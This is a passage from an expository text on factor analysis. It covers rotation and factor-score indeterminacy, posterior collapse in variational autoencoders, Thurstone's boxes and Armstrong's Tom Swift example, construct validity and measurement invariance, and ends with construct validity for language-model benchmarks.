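The solution in the last column comes from oblique rotation, in which the axes need not be at right angles. An analyst can replace the loadings Λ with ΛT⁻¹ and the factor correlations Φ with TΦTᵀ, where T is any invertible matrix that keeps each factor's variance at 1. The T's cancel, so ΛΦΛᵀ stays the same. Thurstone favored oblique axes because the clusters he found were correlated, and such axes often bring small loadings closer to zero. They also make the indeterminacy worse, because an oblique rotation of m factors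 has m(m − 1) free angles, twice as many as an orthogonal one.

In the oblique solution, g appears in the correlation between the factors rather than in the loadings. Factor-analyzing the factors themselves would recover it. If one general factor influenced both abilities equally and explained their correlation, each would load on it at √0.85 = 0.92.

Psychologists found a general factor in Thurstone's own results in both of these ways. In his best-known study (1938), Thurstone used simple structure and described several primary mental abilities, such as number and word fluency, instead of one general ability. Wrigley, Saunders and Neuhaus applied quartimax to the same tests in *Application of the Quartimax Method of Rotation to Thurstone's Primary Mental Abilities* (1958). Their solution was reasonably similar to Thurstone's, and the main difference was that it had a general factor. It agreed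 very closely with two earlier reanalyses of the same correlations, by Holzinger and Harman and by Eysenck. *Factorial analysis of Thurstone's seven primary abilities* (1943) started from the ability scores of 170 engineering students instead of from individual tests. It found a general factor as well as factors for reasoning, verbal ability and, tentatively, memory, and noted that Thurstone and his wife had themselves found a general factor in eighth-graders.

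Gould was therefore right that g can vanish from a table of loadings, but the positive correlations it summarizes remain, and Thurstone's abilities describe those same correlations. The reanalyses don't show that g is real, either, because quartimax favors a general factor whenever the tests correlate strongly enough, as in the example, and any set of positively correlated ability scores has a leading factor with positive loadings.

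### Giving interpretability a score

Analysts now have many rotation methods to choose from, and they often pick the result that is easiest to interpret. Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, turn this judgment into a number. Their Interpretability Index is

I = √(ECV × GS)

ECV, the explained common variance, is the share of the variables' total variance that the factors explain. GS measures sparseness, meaning how far each factor's loadings are concentrated on a few variables. For one factor with loadings λ on p variables, it is

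(p^(1/4) − ‖λ‖₂/‖λ‖₄) / (p^(1/4) − 1)

where ‖λ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared loadings and ‖λ‖₄ is the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers. The measure is 1 if only one loading differs from zero, and 0 if all the loadings are equally large. GS is a weighted average over the factors, in which factors that explain more variance count for more.

Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues scored ten rotations on each of five well-known datasets. For one dataset, the results of 301 people on 24 mental tests, they used four factors. The index was 0.326 without rotation and 0.440 with varimax. Infomax, an oblique method, scored highest at 0.489. The oblique methods had similar scores, so to choose among them they turned Thurstone's five criteria into numerical checks, counting loadings up to 0.10 as negligible and loadings of at least 0.40 as important. The failure rate, averaged over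 the five criteria, was 6.7% for infomax and 3.3% for geomin, another oblique method, so they recommended geomin. The choice between varimax and an oblique rotation mattered less in data on 26 personality questions, where varimax scored 0.477 and the best oblique rotation scored 0.496.

ECV is the same for every rotation, so the index differs between rotations only because their sparseness differs. For the four positively correlated tests above, the index would be 0 for the quartimax solution, 0.33 for varimax and 0.54 for the correlated factors. A general factor on which all tests load equally always has a sparseness of zero, although "general ability" is about as easy to understand as "verbal ability". Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues overstate their case when they write that a high index together with few failed checks confirms that the structure "reflects real data properties", because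 both measures improve with more zeros and would tend to agree whatever had produced the data. The index still makes the choice of rotation explicit and repeatable, which is an improvement on choosing by eye.

### Zeros set in advance

To get further, an analyst has to assume something about how the data arose. The most direct assumption is that particular loadings are zero. This is the basis of confirmatory factor analysis, which the Swedish statistician Karl Jöreskog developed in the late 1960s. The analyst sets these loadings to zero before fitting the model, then estimates the others.

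Two zero loadings are needed to fix the axes of two correlated factors. For example, we could assume that vocabulary doesn't depend on numerical ability and that addition doesn't depend on verbal ability. The data can't contradict these two assumptions, because the axes of almost any two-factor solution can be rotated to satisfy them. If we also assume that reading doesn't depend on numerical ability and that number series doesn't depend on verbal ability, we can predict that the tetrad difference that uses only the four correlations between a verbal and a numerical test should be zero.

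A table that violated this prediction would refute the model, but a table that satisfies it is weaker evidence in the model's favor. The table for the four positively correlated tests satisfies it, since every correlation between a verbal and a numerical test is 0.45, but a general factor with a contrast implies the same correlations. The zeros have to come from knowledge of the tests, such as knowing that an arithmetic test contains no words, and researchers often lack that knowledge.

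### Sparse loadings

A weaker assumption is that many loadings are zero, without specifying which ones. Freyaldenhoven (2020), in *Identification Through Sparsity in Factor Models*, proves that this can be enough to determine the axes. The proof uses the same observation as simple structure. If two factors each affect only some of the variables, a mixture of the two will usually affect every variable that either one affects, so mixing removes zeros. Estimated loadings are never exactly zero, so counting zeros doesn't work in practice. Freyaldenhoven's method instead minimizes the sum of the absolute loadings while keeping the sum of their squares fixed. In the first four-test example, the sum of the absolute loadings for each factor is 1.4 with the verbal and numerical axes and 1.98 after the 45-degree turn.

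The method recovers the loadings of a "local" factor, meaning one that has little or no effect on enough of the variables that the other factors affect. The number needed depends on how similar the factors' loadings are on the variables they share. For two factors with unrelated, normally distributed loadings, two such variables would be enough if the analyst could count exact zeros. With estimated loadings that are only approximately sparse, the required number grows in proportion to n^(3/4), where n is the total number of variables. A factor that affects every variable is never local, so sparsity could identify Thurstone's group factors but couldn't identify Spearman's g or show that g is absent.

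Freyaldenhoven simulated 207 variables and two factors, each affecting 120 of the variables. The loadings from principal components, a standard way of extracting factors, had a cosine similarity of about 0.78 with the true loadings, where 1 means the same direction. The rotation raised this to 0.99. In a larger simulation with one general and three local factors, the method recovered all three local factors but not the general one.

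Data can also provide evidence against this assumption. If every factor affects every variable, no rotation will have many loadings near zero, except in unusual cases where the factors have proportional loadings on many variables. Freyaldenhoven turns this into a statistical test by comparing the number of small loadings in the sparsest rotation with the number expected if loadings were normally distributed. In simulations, the test detected local factors almost every time if more than a quarter of the loadings on at least one factor were zero.

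In an application to the daily returns of 272 stocks from five markets, each of the eight principal components loaded on most of the stocks. After rotation, one factor was concentrated almost entirely on Middle Eastern stocks, two on American stocks and one on British stocks. The method didn't use information about where the companies were based, so this match with the markets supports the interpretation better than a plausible name given afterwards. Economists who use factor models of the macroeconomy often can't offer such evidence. Freyaldenhoven points out that they tend to interpret individual factors despite warning that this can't be done.

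### Independent factors that don't follow a bell curve

The rotation proof concerned only correlations, but the full distribution of the data can contain more information. Suppose verbal and numerical ability are independent and each is either high (+1) or low (−1) with equal probability. People then fall into four equal groups at the corners of a square. Turning the axes 45 degrees replaces the two abilities with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. These are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is nonzero the other is zero. An analyst who assumes that the real factors are independent can therefore reject the turned axes.

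This doesn't work if the factors follow normal distributions. Two independent normal factors with equal variances form a circular cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Rohe and Zeng cite James Clerk Maxwell's 1860 theorem that the normal distribution is the only one for which independent variables have this property. Independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, therefore relies on non-normal components. If x = Bz and the components of z are independent and non-normal, the data determine the mixing table B apart from the order and scale of its columns. According to *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), the result fails if even two components are normal.

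Rohe and Zeng use the same idea to defend varimax, which textbooks usually present as an aid to interpretation. They prove that, with enough data, varimax finds the true axes if the factors are independent and their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's deviations from its mean, divided by the square of its variance, and it is 3 for a normal distribution. The kurtosis condition can't be dropped, because in the example with high and low abilities, the kurtosis is 1 on the true axes and 2 on the turned ones, so varimax applied to people's factor values would choose the wrong axes.

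A factor that is zero in more than five-sixths of cases always has a kurtosis above 3, so sparse factors meet that part of the condition. Sparse autoencoders also rely on most of their features being zero for any input. Rohe and Zeng's example is a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the words they contain. The plots showed Thurstone's streaks, and varimax aligned them with the axes. Most articles plausibly have nothing to do with a given topic, so the method suits this kind of data.

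It suits mental abilities less well. Abilities are probably not independent, and their distributions may be close to normal. Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, gives a sample size sufficient for varimax to find the axes, which grows rapidly as the kurtosis approaches 3 from above. Close to 3, halving the distance to 3 roughly quadruples the sample size. If an ability were the sum of 810 of Thomson's bonds, each equally likely to be high or low, its kurtosis would be 2.998. Varimax would not be guaranteed to find the axes below 3, and any other method that relied on kurtosis would need a very large sample to tell such abilities from normally distributed ones.

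## Why a person's score on a factor is not fully determined

Even when an analyst knows every loading exactly and has chosen the axes, the test scores don't fully determine each person's value on each factor. This problem, called factor score indeterminacy, is separate from rotation indeterminacy. It affects even Spearman's one-factor model, which has only one axis and so can't be rotated. A larger sample doesn't help, because the problem remains when the analyst knows the correlations for the whole population.

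### More unknowns than scores

Take four mental tests that each have a loading of 0.6 on g. For any one person, the model gives four equations:

xⱼ = 0.6g + εⱼ, for j = 1, 2, 3, 4

The analyst knows the four scores, but g and the four unique parts make five unknowns. In general there are p scores and m + p unknowns, since the model has m common factors and p unique parts. Another test adds an equation, but it also adds another unique part, so the shortage never shrinks. (Sparse autoencoders with more features than the layer has dimensions face a similar shortage.)

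The model also requires that, across the population, g has a variance of 1 and the unique parts correlate neither with g nor with one another. Infinitely many sets of values meet these requirements. To construct some, start with the best linear estimate of g from the tests, ĝ, which in this example is 0.29 times the sum of the four scores. The correlation between ĝ and g is the multiple correlation ρ. With a single factor,

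ρ² = S / (1 + S), where S = Σⱼ λⱼ² / (1 − λⱼ²)

Each test contributes 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625 to S, so S is 2.25 and ρ² is 0.69. The tests therefore account for 69% of the variance of g.

The estimate ĝ can't itself be g, because its variance is 0.69 instead of 1 and what it leaves of each test score still correlates with it. Now let s be any variable with a variance of 1 that is uncorrelated with all four tests, such as a list of random numbers from a computer, and define

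g′ = ĝ + √(1 − ρ²) s = ĝ + 0.55s

This variable meets every requirement. It has a variance of 1 and correlates at 0.6 with each test, and the unique parts it implies are uncorrelated with it and with one another. The same is true of g″ = ĝ − 0.55s. For a person with average scores on all four tests, ĝ is zero. If that person's value of s is 1, g′ is 0.55 standard deviations above average, at about the 71st percentile, and g″ is at about the 29th.

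### Guttman's index

The correlation between g′ and g″ is ρ² − (1 − ρ²), or 2ρ² − 1. The psychologist Louis Guttman proposed this number as an index of indeterminacy in 1955, because it is the lowest possible correlation between two valid versions of a factor.

| Number of tests | Loading of each test | ρ² | Lowest correlation between two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
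| 16 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 216 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

According to *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023), estimated scores should share at least 50% of their variance with the factor, and 80% or 90% would be a more reasonable standard. The 50% minimum is very lenient, because at that level two valid versions of the factor can be uncorrelated. With loadings of 0.6, eight tests are needed to reach 80% and sixteen to reach 90%. According to documentation from the Personality Project, the factor analysis routine in the R package psych reports an estimate of this shared variance, ρ², by default.

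g′ and g″ have the same loadings, so a psychologist who names factors from their loadings would give both the same name. Peeters concludes that the loadings and factor correlations don't determine what a factor means. They also don't determine how the factor relates to anything outside the test battery. If a measure of musical memory, say, is uncorrelated with all four tests, it can take the place of s, and it then correlates at 0.55 with g′ and at −0.55 with g″.

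Steiger (1994), in *Factor Analysis in the 1980’s and the 1990’s*, argues that analysts should name a factor by the weights used to estimate it, because the estimate is all they know about it. These weights can differ from the loadings. In the earlier example of verbal and numerical factors that correlate at 0.85, the verbal tests have zero loadings on the numerical factor. But the best estimate of that factor gives each numerical test a weight of 0.36 and each verbal test 0.19, because verbal scores help predict numerical ability.

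### The dispute from Wilson to Maraun

The mathematician Edwin Bidwell Wilson discovered the problem in 1928 while reviewing Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man* for *Science*. He pointed out that more than one variable could serve as g. This conflicted with Spearman's view of g as a definite quantity that each person has, and Spearman was still defending its uniqueness in 1934. By Peeters's account, H. T. H. Piaggio showed in the 1930s that g splits into a part that the tests determine and a part that they don't, and that the second part vanishes as the number of tests goes to infinity. Guttman extended this work to several correlated factors.

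Psychologists then paid little attention to the problem until the 1970s, when Schönemann and Wang (1972), in *Some new results on factor indeterminacy*, helped reopen the dispute. They derived bounds on the minimum average correlation between two equivalent sets of correlated factors, and used real data to judge how much the indeterminacy matters in practice. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, notes that few textbooks on multivariate statistics mention the problem, so many researchers who use factor scores don't know that other scores would fit equally well.

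In the 1980s David Bartholomew argued that psychologists had created the puzzle by treating a person's factor value as an unknown constant instead of a random variable. Before seeing any scores, the analyst assumes a prior distribution for g, which is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After seeing them, the analyst has a narrower posterior distribution, with a mean of ĝ and a variance of 1 − ρ². With four tests loading 0.6, there is a 95% posterior probability that g is within 1.09 of ĝ. With sixteen such tests, the margin is 0.62. On this view, factor scores are uncertain in the same way as any other estimate, and the analyst should report the uncertainty.

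The psychologist Michael Maraun rejected this view in a 1996 article, published with commentaries in *Multivariate Behavioral Research*. He argued that satisfying the model's equations is the only criterion for being a common factor of a set of tests. If so, every variable that satisfies them is a common factor, and there is no single quantity for the analyst to be uncertain about.

Both sides accept the mathematics, and 1 − ρ² measures the problem on either view. They disagree about whether anything besides the equations identifies the factor. If four thermometers give slightly different readings of the air temperature, one could combine the readings with random numbers and get a variable that fits the factor model perfectly. Nobody would call it the temperature, because physicists define temperature without reference to those four thermometers. Bartholomew's interval then describes our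 uncertainty about a real quantity. If Jensen's brain property exists, the same would be true of g. But we can't establish from the test scores that it exists, and without a definition of g that is independent of the tests, Maraun's conclusion is hard to avoid.

Peeters recommends measuring the uncertainty but agrees with Maraun on the main point, because the average of the posterior, ĝ, still lacks the properties the model requires of a factor. Steiger is sympathetic to replacing factors with components, which are weighted sums of the observed scores. Every person therefore has a definite value on a component, but a component can't be a common cause of the scores.

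One commentator on Maraun's article objected that if indeterminacy were a reason to discard the factor model, psychologists would have to discard almost all their measurement methods. The commentator proposed instead to define a factor by a whole domain of behavior, of which the tests in use are only a selection.

### Adding variables without limit

Peeters proves a general version of Piaggio's result. As the number of observed variables grows without limit, ρ² approaches 1 for every factor, all valid versions of a factor become indistinguishable, and the posterior shrinks to a single point. No finite number of variables removes the indeterminacy completely. The result doesn't require normal distributions.

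It does require several other assumptions. The analyst must know the number of factors, which must stay finite as variables are added. The loadings, factor correlations and unique variances must have unique values once the axes are settled, and no unique variance can be zero. Every new variable must obey the same model. Each factor must influence a fixed share of the variables, and that influence can be weak relative to their unique variation but can't shrink toward zero. When unique parts correlate, Peeters also rules out exact cancellations among the parameters. As an example of shrinking influence, suppose researchers add the best tests first and the kth test contributes only 1/k² to S. Then S stays below 1.65 and ρ² stays below 0.63, however many tests they add.

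The assumption that new variables obey the same model is the hardest to justify, because researchers can't know whether tests they have not yet given will depend on the same factors. Steiger objected to this assumption in 1994, when others used it to defend factor analysis. He wrote that indeterminacy disappears only in "a kind of factor analytic never-never land", and he expected that new tests would almost never fit the same model in practice.

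Even when the assumption holds, the choice of new tests can determine which factor emerges. Suppose two psychologists start with the same four tests. One adds many tests that depend on g′ and the other adds many that depend on g″, with independent unique parts in each case. Both batteries fit a one-factor model, and in both the factor's indeterminacy eventually disappears, but the two factors correlate at 0.38. The psychologists could discover the difference only by giving both sets of added tests to the same people.

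Peeters accepts that the factor model may not suit traditional surveys and recommends it for data with hundreds or thousands of variables, such as high-resolution images. Peeters also argues that researchers are justified in treating a factor as real when the model describes the data well and the factor values can be recovered. Thomson's bonds are a reason for caution about this argument. Averaging the scores on enough randomly assembled tests would recover each person's G, the sum of all the bonds, almost exactly, even though G consists of thousands of unrelated causes.

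### Posterior collapse in generative networks

Peeters connects indeterminacy to posterior collapse, a known failure of variational autoencoders. These neural networks describe each input, such as an image, by a small number of latent variables and learn to generate similar inputs from them. One part of the network, the encoder, maps each input to an approximate posterior distribution over the latent variables. In posterior collapse, this distribution is the same as the prior for every input, so the latent variables carry no information about the input. Researchers usually attribute the collapse to the approximate training objective, the optimization, or a generating network flexible enough to model the data without the latent variables.

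The one-factor model can produce the same result without any of these causes, because its posterior is known exactly. If the four tests had loadings of only 0.07, ρ² would be 0.02. Everyone's estimate would be close to zero, with a posterior variance of 0.98, so the posterior would hardly differ from the prior. Posterior collapse is then the extreme case of factor score indeterminacy. Peeters concludes from this that collapse is a characteristic of deep generative models rather than of the way researchers train them. Better training can't recover information that the observed variables don't contain, but training could still fail when they contain plenty.

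Peeters expects the problem to get worse in networks with several layers of latent variables, where each layer generates the one below. The latent variables of one layer act as the observed variables for the next, but there are fewer of them and their values are already uncertain. For example, a linear network might have 64 observed variables, 16 latent variables in the first layer, 4 in the second and 1 at the top, with each latent variable influencing four variables in the layer below with a loading of 0.6. Then ρ² is 0.69 in the first layer, 0.57 in the second and 0.51 at the top. If all 64 observed variables depended directly on a single factor with the same loading, ρ² would be 0.97.

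Peeters goes further and argues that, apart from degenerate cases, some layer must collapse completely. The linear example doesn't support this. With more layers of the same kind, ρ² would level off at about 0.41, although it would fall toward zero if the loadings were 0.5 or less. As a remedy, Peeters proposes using only one generative layer, with very many observed variables, and having each higher layer compute its values from the layer below.

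## Testing whether a factor's name is right

Factor analysts usually name a factor after the variables with the largest loadings on it. To check whether the names are right, they can run a known-answer test, in which they apply the method to data whose true structure they know. The two best-known tests both used rectangular boxes but gave different results.

### Thurstone's boxes

A box's length x, width y and height z determine its shape and size. fungible's *ThurstoneBox26* (2024), a documentation page for statistical software, distinguishes two sets of box data that Thurstone used. In 1940 he made up 20 boxes and calculated 20 variables for each. fungible's *Factor Pattern and Factor Correlations for Thurstone's 20 hypothetical box attributes* (2024) lists all 20 variables, including x², xy, 2x + 2y, log x and eˣ. For his 1947 textbook, his laboratory measured 30 real boxes, and he calculated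 26 variables from the measurements.

In *Second-Order Factors*, Thurstone (1944) describes how he treated each box as a person and each variable as a test score of unknown composition. The correlations gave three factors with a clear simple structure, and these matched length, width and height. The factors were correlated, because large boxes tend to be large in every dimension.

Revelle (2024) uses a later solution for the 20 made-up boxes to check rotation software. Nine of the variables depend on only one dimension, and each loads at least 0.96 on the factor for that dimension (about 92% of its variance) and no more than 0.06 on the others. The product xy loads 0.48 on length, 0.77 on width and 0.002 on height.

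Thurstone also found that one further factor could explain the correlations among length, width and height, and he called it size. He studied this more closely with 32 trapezoids, each determined by four lengths. From 16 measurements of each figure he recovered four factors matching the four lengths, and a single general factor accounted for nearly all the correlation among those four factors. The general factor arose because he had chosen lengths that produced big and small figures but few extreme shapes. If he had chosen the four lengths independently, there would have been no general factor. "Size" is a reasonable name for the factor, but the factor reflects how he made up the sample rather than a fifth length.

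The general factor in mental tests could have a similar origin. Thurstone warned that abilities may correlate in a group of people only because of how researchers selected the group. He thought that if one general factor kept explaining the correlations in groups selected in different ways, researchers would have to look for its cause.

### Tom Swift's metal blocks

Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, describes a fictional operations researcher, Tom Swift, who has to classify 63 metal blocks. He knows factor analysis but no geometry, metallurgy or economics. His staff measure 11 variables, of which five (thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound) determine the other six.

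Swift extracted principal components, kept three, and rotated them while keeping them uncorrelated. They accounted for 90.7% of the variance. The table lists every loading of at least 0.70, ignoring signs:

| Swift's name | Variables and loadings |
|---|---|
| Compactness | Thickness 0.94, volume 0.93, surface area 0.86, width 0.74, weight 0.72, total edge length 0.70 |
| Intensity | Density 0.96, cost per pound 0.92 |
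| Shortness | Length 0.95, internal diagonal 0.88, cross-sectional area 0.74 |

Swift found the factors hard to interpret, especially "compactness". He then added nine physical properties of the metals, such as hardness and melting point. Five factors now explained almost 90% of the variance, and with much difficulty he named them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. Armstrong had in mind real research such as a 1949 study by the psychologist Raymond Cattell, which reduced 72 variables for 69 national cultures to 12 factors, one of which was "bourgeois philistinism".

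Even without naming a factor, Swift could have wrongly concluded that volume and surface area measure the same thing, because they correlated at 0.969 across his 63 blocks. That high correlation came from the shapes of those blocks. A cube with edges of 2 has a surface area of 24 and a volume of 8, but a square sheet 0.1 thick with the same surface area has a volume of 1.1.

### Repairing the analysis

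Preacher and MacCallum (2003) wrote the main published defense of factor analysis, *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*. They blame Swift's choices for the bad factors. Armstrong's data were no longer available, so they used a correlation table that the psychologist Ledyard Tucker had reconstructed from Armstrong's procedure. Swift's method gave nearly the same three components on this table.

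Preacher and MacCallum criticize six of Swift's choices. He kept only components that explained more variance than a single variable does, so he dropped the fourth component. He used principal components, which mix the variance that variables share with the variance unique to each. He ignored loadings below 0.70, had only one variable for cost, and included variables such as volume, which is a product of the dimensions rather than a weighted sum. He also forced the factors to be uncorrelated, although Armstrong had generated the blocks so that width was never less than thickness and length never less than width. When Preacher and MacCallum generated 10,000 blocks by the same rules, thickness and width correlated at 0.60.

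They then fitted a common factor model with correlated factors. A comparison with random data suggested four factors. Thickness, width and length each had their own factor, with a loading above 1 on that factor and no more than 0.12 on any other. Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate. Density and cost per pound shared the fourth factor, with loadings of 1.00 and 0.75.

This answers much of Armstrong's criticism. Armstrong showed that keeping four components would give Swift something like thickness, width, length and intensity, but argued that Swift had no reason to prefer them without a theory. The comparison with random data provides a reason that doesn't depend on knowing the answer. However, Preacher and MacCallum also chose four factors because they were easy to interpret, which is easier to judge when one knows what the factors should be. The variance explained would not have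 helped Swift much, since in the reconstructed table three components explain 90% and four explain 95%.

Density and cost still share a factor because Armstrong used only nine metals, and the denser ones tended to cost more. To separate the two properties, Swift would have needed other metals, such as titanium, which is less than half as dense as lead but costs several times as much per pound.

Preacher and MacCallum note that Thurstone had analyzed his boxes correctly decades earlier by letting the factors correlate. Allowing correlation was only part of the reason for his success. Browne (2001) reports in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis* that direct quartimin, the rotation Preacher and MacCallum used to repair Swift's analysis, fails on Thurstone's own 26-variable box data. Varimax also fails. Both methods favor solutions in which each variable loads on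 only one factor, but 23 of the 26 variables depend on two or three dimensions.

Analysts can recover the dimensions if they use what they know about boxes. Browne notes that Thurstone's rotation by hand took weeks and gave the analyst many opportunities to use such knowledge. The solution Revelle uses also relied on it, because the analyst specified in advance which 27 of the 60 loadings should be close to zero. Thurstone's boxes therefore show that a factor model can represent the true dimensions, but they are weaker evidence that someone who didn't know the dimensions would find them. *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* adds that the box study, like later ones with balls and cups of coffee, was a single demonstration.

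### Predictions that could fail

Psychologists can't check the name of a mental factor by measuring the factor directly. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed another way to support the name, which they called construct validity. Until then, psychologists had usually judged a test by how well it predicted some outcome, such as job performance (Revelle 2024, *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*). A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers infer from behavior. Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of lawlike relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. A name is well supported if the network implies many predictions that could have failed but turn out to be right.

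The name "compactness" for Swift's factor would quickly fail such a test. Two solid cubes of different sizes are equally compact in the ordinary sense, but the larger one would have a far more extreme value on the factor because it has more thickness, volume and surface area. If a mental factor is correctly named "numerical ability", people with high scores should learn algebra faster, and simplifying the wording of arithmetic problems should change the scores very little. If simpler wording raised the scores of poor readers a lot, the tests would be measuring reading as well.

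A successful prediction gives little support to a factor's name if other plausible names imply the same prediction. For example, "numerical ability" implies that scores will correlate with school marks, but so do "general ability" and "diligence". A failed prediction can also be hard to interpret, because the fault may lie in the test, the theory about the construct, or how the researchers ran the study.

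Armstrong similarly recommended making predictions before the analysis. If Swift had written down how many factors he expected and which variables should go together, agreement with the results would have been evidence of construct validity. He instead named the factors after seeing the loadings, so the names were untested.

### Separating traits from methods

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this idea into a procedure in 1959. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and arranging all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here is an invented example, in which people answer a questionnaire about their own sociability and conscientiousness, and friends rate them on the same two traits:

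| | Sociability, questionnaire | Conscientiousness, questionnaire | Sociability, friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, questionnaire | 0.45 | | |
| Sociability, friends | 0.36 | 0.09 | |
| Conscientiousness, friends | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Measures of the same trait correlate at 0.36 across methods, compared with 0.09 for measures that share neither trait nor method. This is some evidence that the two methods measure the same traits, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. But different traits measured by the same method correlate more highly, at 0.45. The scores therefore lack discriminant validity, meaning they don't distinguish the traits well enough.

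A simple model would produce this table. Suppose every score is 0.6 times the trait plus 0.6 times a method effect plus error, where the traits and method effects have a variance of 1. On the questionnaire, the method effect might be a wish to look good. For the friends, it might be how much they like the person. If the two traits correlate at 0.25 and the method effects are independent of everything else, the correlations are:

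- same trait, different methods: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- different traits, same method: 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.45
- different traits, different methods: 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09

Each score then contains as much method variance as trait variance. An analyst who extracted two principal components from the four scores and rotated them with varimax would get a simple structure. Both questionnaire scores would load 0.84 on one component and 0.13 on the other, and the friends' ratings would show the opposite pattern. The analyst might look for two personality traits behind these components, but the correct names would be "questionnaire" and "friends".

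Real data often look better than this. Revelle cites an early example, published by Carroll in 1952, that measured five personality traits by self-ratings, questionnaires and peer ratings. Measures of the same trait by different methods agreed more than measures of different traits by the same method. Such evidence is stronger when the methods differ more. If peers base their ratings on what people say about themselves, peer ratings and self-ratings share a source of error, which may explain part of the correlation between them.

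### Whether a score means the same in two groups

A name that is right for one group of people may be wrong for another. To examine this, researchers add an intercept to the factor model:

x = τ + λξ + ε

The intercept τ (tau) is the expected score of someone whose factor value ξ is zero. Measurement invariance means that people with the same factor value have the same expected score regardless of group, which requires the intercept and loading to be the same in every group.

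Suppose the expected score on a test of arithmetic word problems is 50 + 6ξ for native speakers of the test's language and 44 + 6ξ for people who learned it later, where ξ is numerical ability and 0 is average. The loadings are equal, so a one-unit difference in ability is worth 6 points in both groups, and researchers can compare how ability relates to other variables in each group. But they can't treat a difference in the groups' average scores as a difference in ability alone, because a second-language speaker one unit above average has an expected score of 50, the same as an average native speaker.

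Unequal loadings cause a different problem, which adding a fixed number of points can't correct because the gap between the groups changes with ξ. If the expected score in the second group were 50 + 3ξ, the groups would have equal expected scores at ξ = 0, but native speakers would be 3 points ahead at ξ = 1 and 3 points behind at ξ = −1.

To test for invariance, researchers fit the model to both groups at once and check whether it fits much worse when they require equal loadings, and then equal intercepts. This can reveal that one test differs between the groups in a way the others don't, but not that all the tests are biased in proportion to their loadings. If the second group's average on every test is lower by half that test's loading, the group's average factor value may be 0.5 lower, or the groups may have the same average factor value and every test's intercept may be lower by half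 its loading. Both explanations imply the same distribution of scores, so the analyst has to assume that at least some of the tests are unbiased.

The same difficulty affects comparisons over time. Average scores on intelligence tests have risen by about 0.3 standard deviations per decade, known as the Flynn effect. Revelle compares this rise to the shadows in Plato's cave, which change length when people move closer to the fire, although the people stay the same size. If the whole increase came from higher intercepts, two generations 30 years apart could have the same average ability even though their average scores differed by 0.9 standard deviations.

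### Whether the attribute has to exist

In 2004, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden rejected Cronbach and Meehl's account and argued that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Measuring a box with a tape is valid in this sense because boxes have lengths and a longer box produces a higher reading. They considered a network of correlations insufficient because it describes what a name means without ensuring that the name refers to anything. For example, the correlations of Spearman's g with tests and school marks are consistent with both a single property of the brain and a sum of Thomson's bonds.

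Borsboom's condition is clear but hard to meet, because it requires an account of how the attribute produces the answers. Such an account is plausible for some narrow abilities. For example, people who have to remember digits while counting backwards probably use the same limited memory for every item. Borsboom later conceded that he had found no believable account for general intelligence, neuroticism or other broad traits. He turned to models in which the parts of a trait affect one another, as abilities do in the mutualism model.

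Revelle complains that the search for latent variables has distracted psychologists from making useful tests. He calls factors "convenient fictions" and objects to treating high internal consistency as evidence of validity. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) for k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r. With 100 items that correlate at only 0.11 on average, alpha is 0.93. A long questionnaire can therefore have a high alpha even if its items have little in common, and alpha doesn't show whether the questionnaire's name is right.

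The factor model may also discard useful information. Revelle reports that nine questions about impulsivity correlated with one another at only 0.11 on average, but people's answers to the same question several weeks apart correlated at 0.52. Much of what each question doesn't share with the others is therefore stable, although analysts often treat it as error. The individual answers might predict behavior better than a factor score does.

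In 1957 the psychologist Jane Loevinger compared tests designed only for prediction to rules for boiling an egg, which contribute nothing to chemistry. Revelle replies that boiling an egg is sometimes more practically important than years of studying chemistry. That is a fair defense of prediction under familiar conditions, but a good predictor may not show what to change. Armstrong suggests that Swift might next predict the total cost of a block from the factors intensity, shortness and compactness. This might work quite well for similar blocks, but to make a cheaper one, Swift would have to know that the cost is the volume times the density times the price per pound.

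### Benchmarks for language models

Machine-learning researchers now face the question of construct validity when they call a language model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test items, "reasoning" or "theory of mind". Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits this work best. Borsboom's account would require evidence that reasoning exists inside a model and causes its answers, but interpretability researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrower things, such as addition. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score, but Freiesleben objects that their account gives little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

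Freiesleben recommends writing down the network before building the benchmark. For reasoning, the network would list tasks such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning, and would state how reasoning should relate to other abilities, such as working memory. Testing the network is easier with language models than with people, because researchers can run the same model on as many benchmarks as they like. Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities with g at the top, but accepts that abilities may be related differently in language models. A failed prediction could therefore mean either that the benchmark doesn't measure reasoning or that the human network doesn't apply to language models.

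## Demand curves, macroeconomic models and the identification of coefficients

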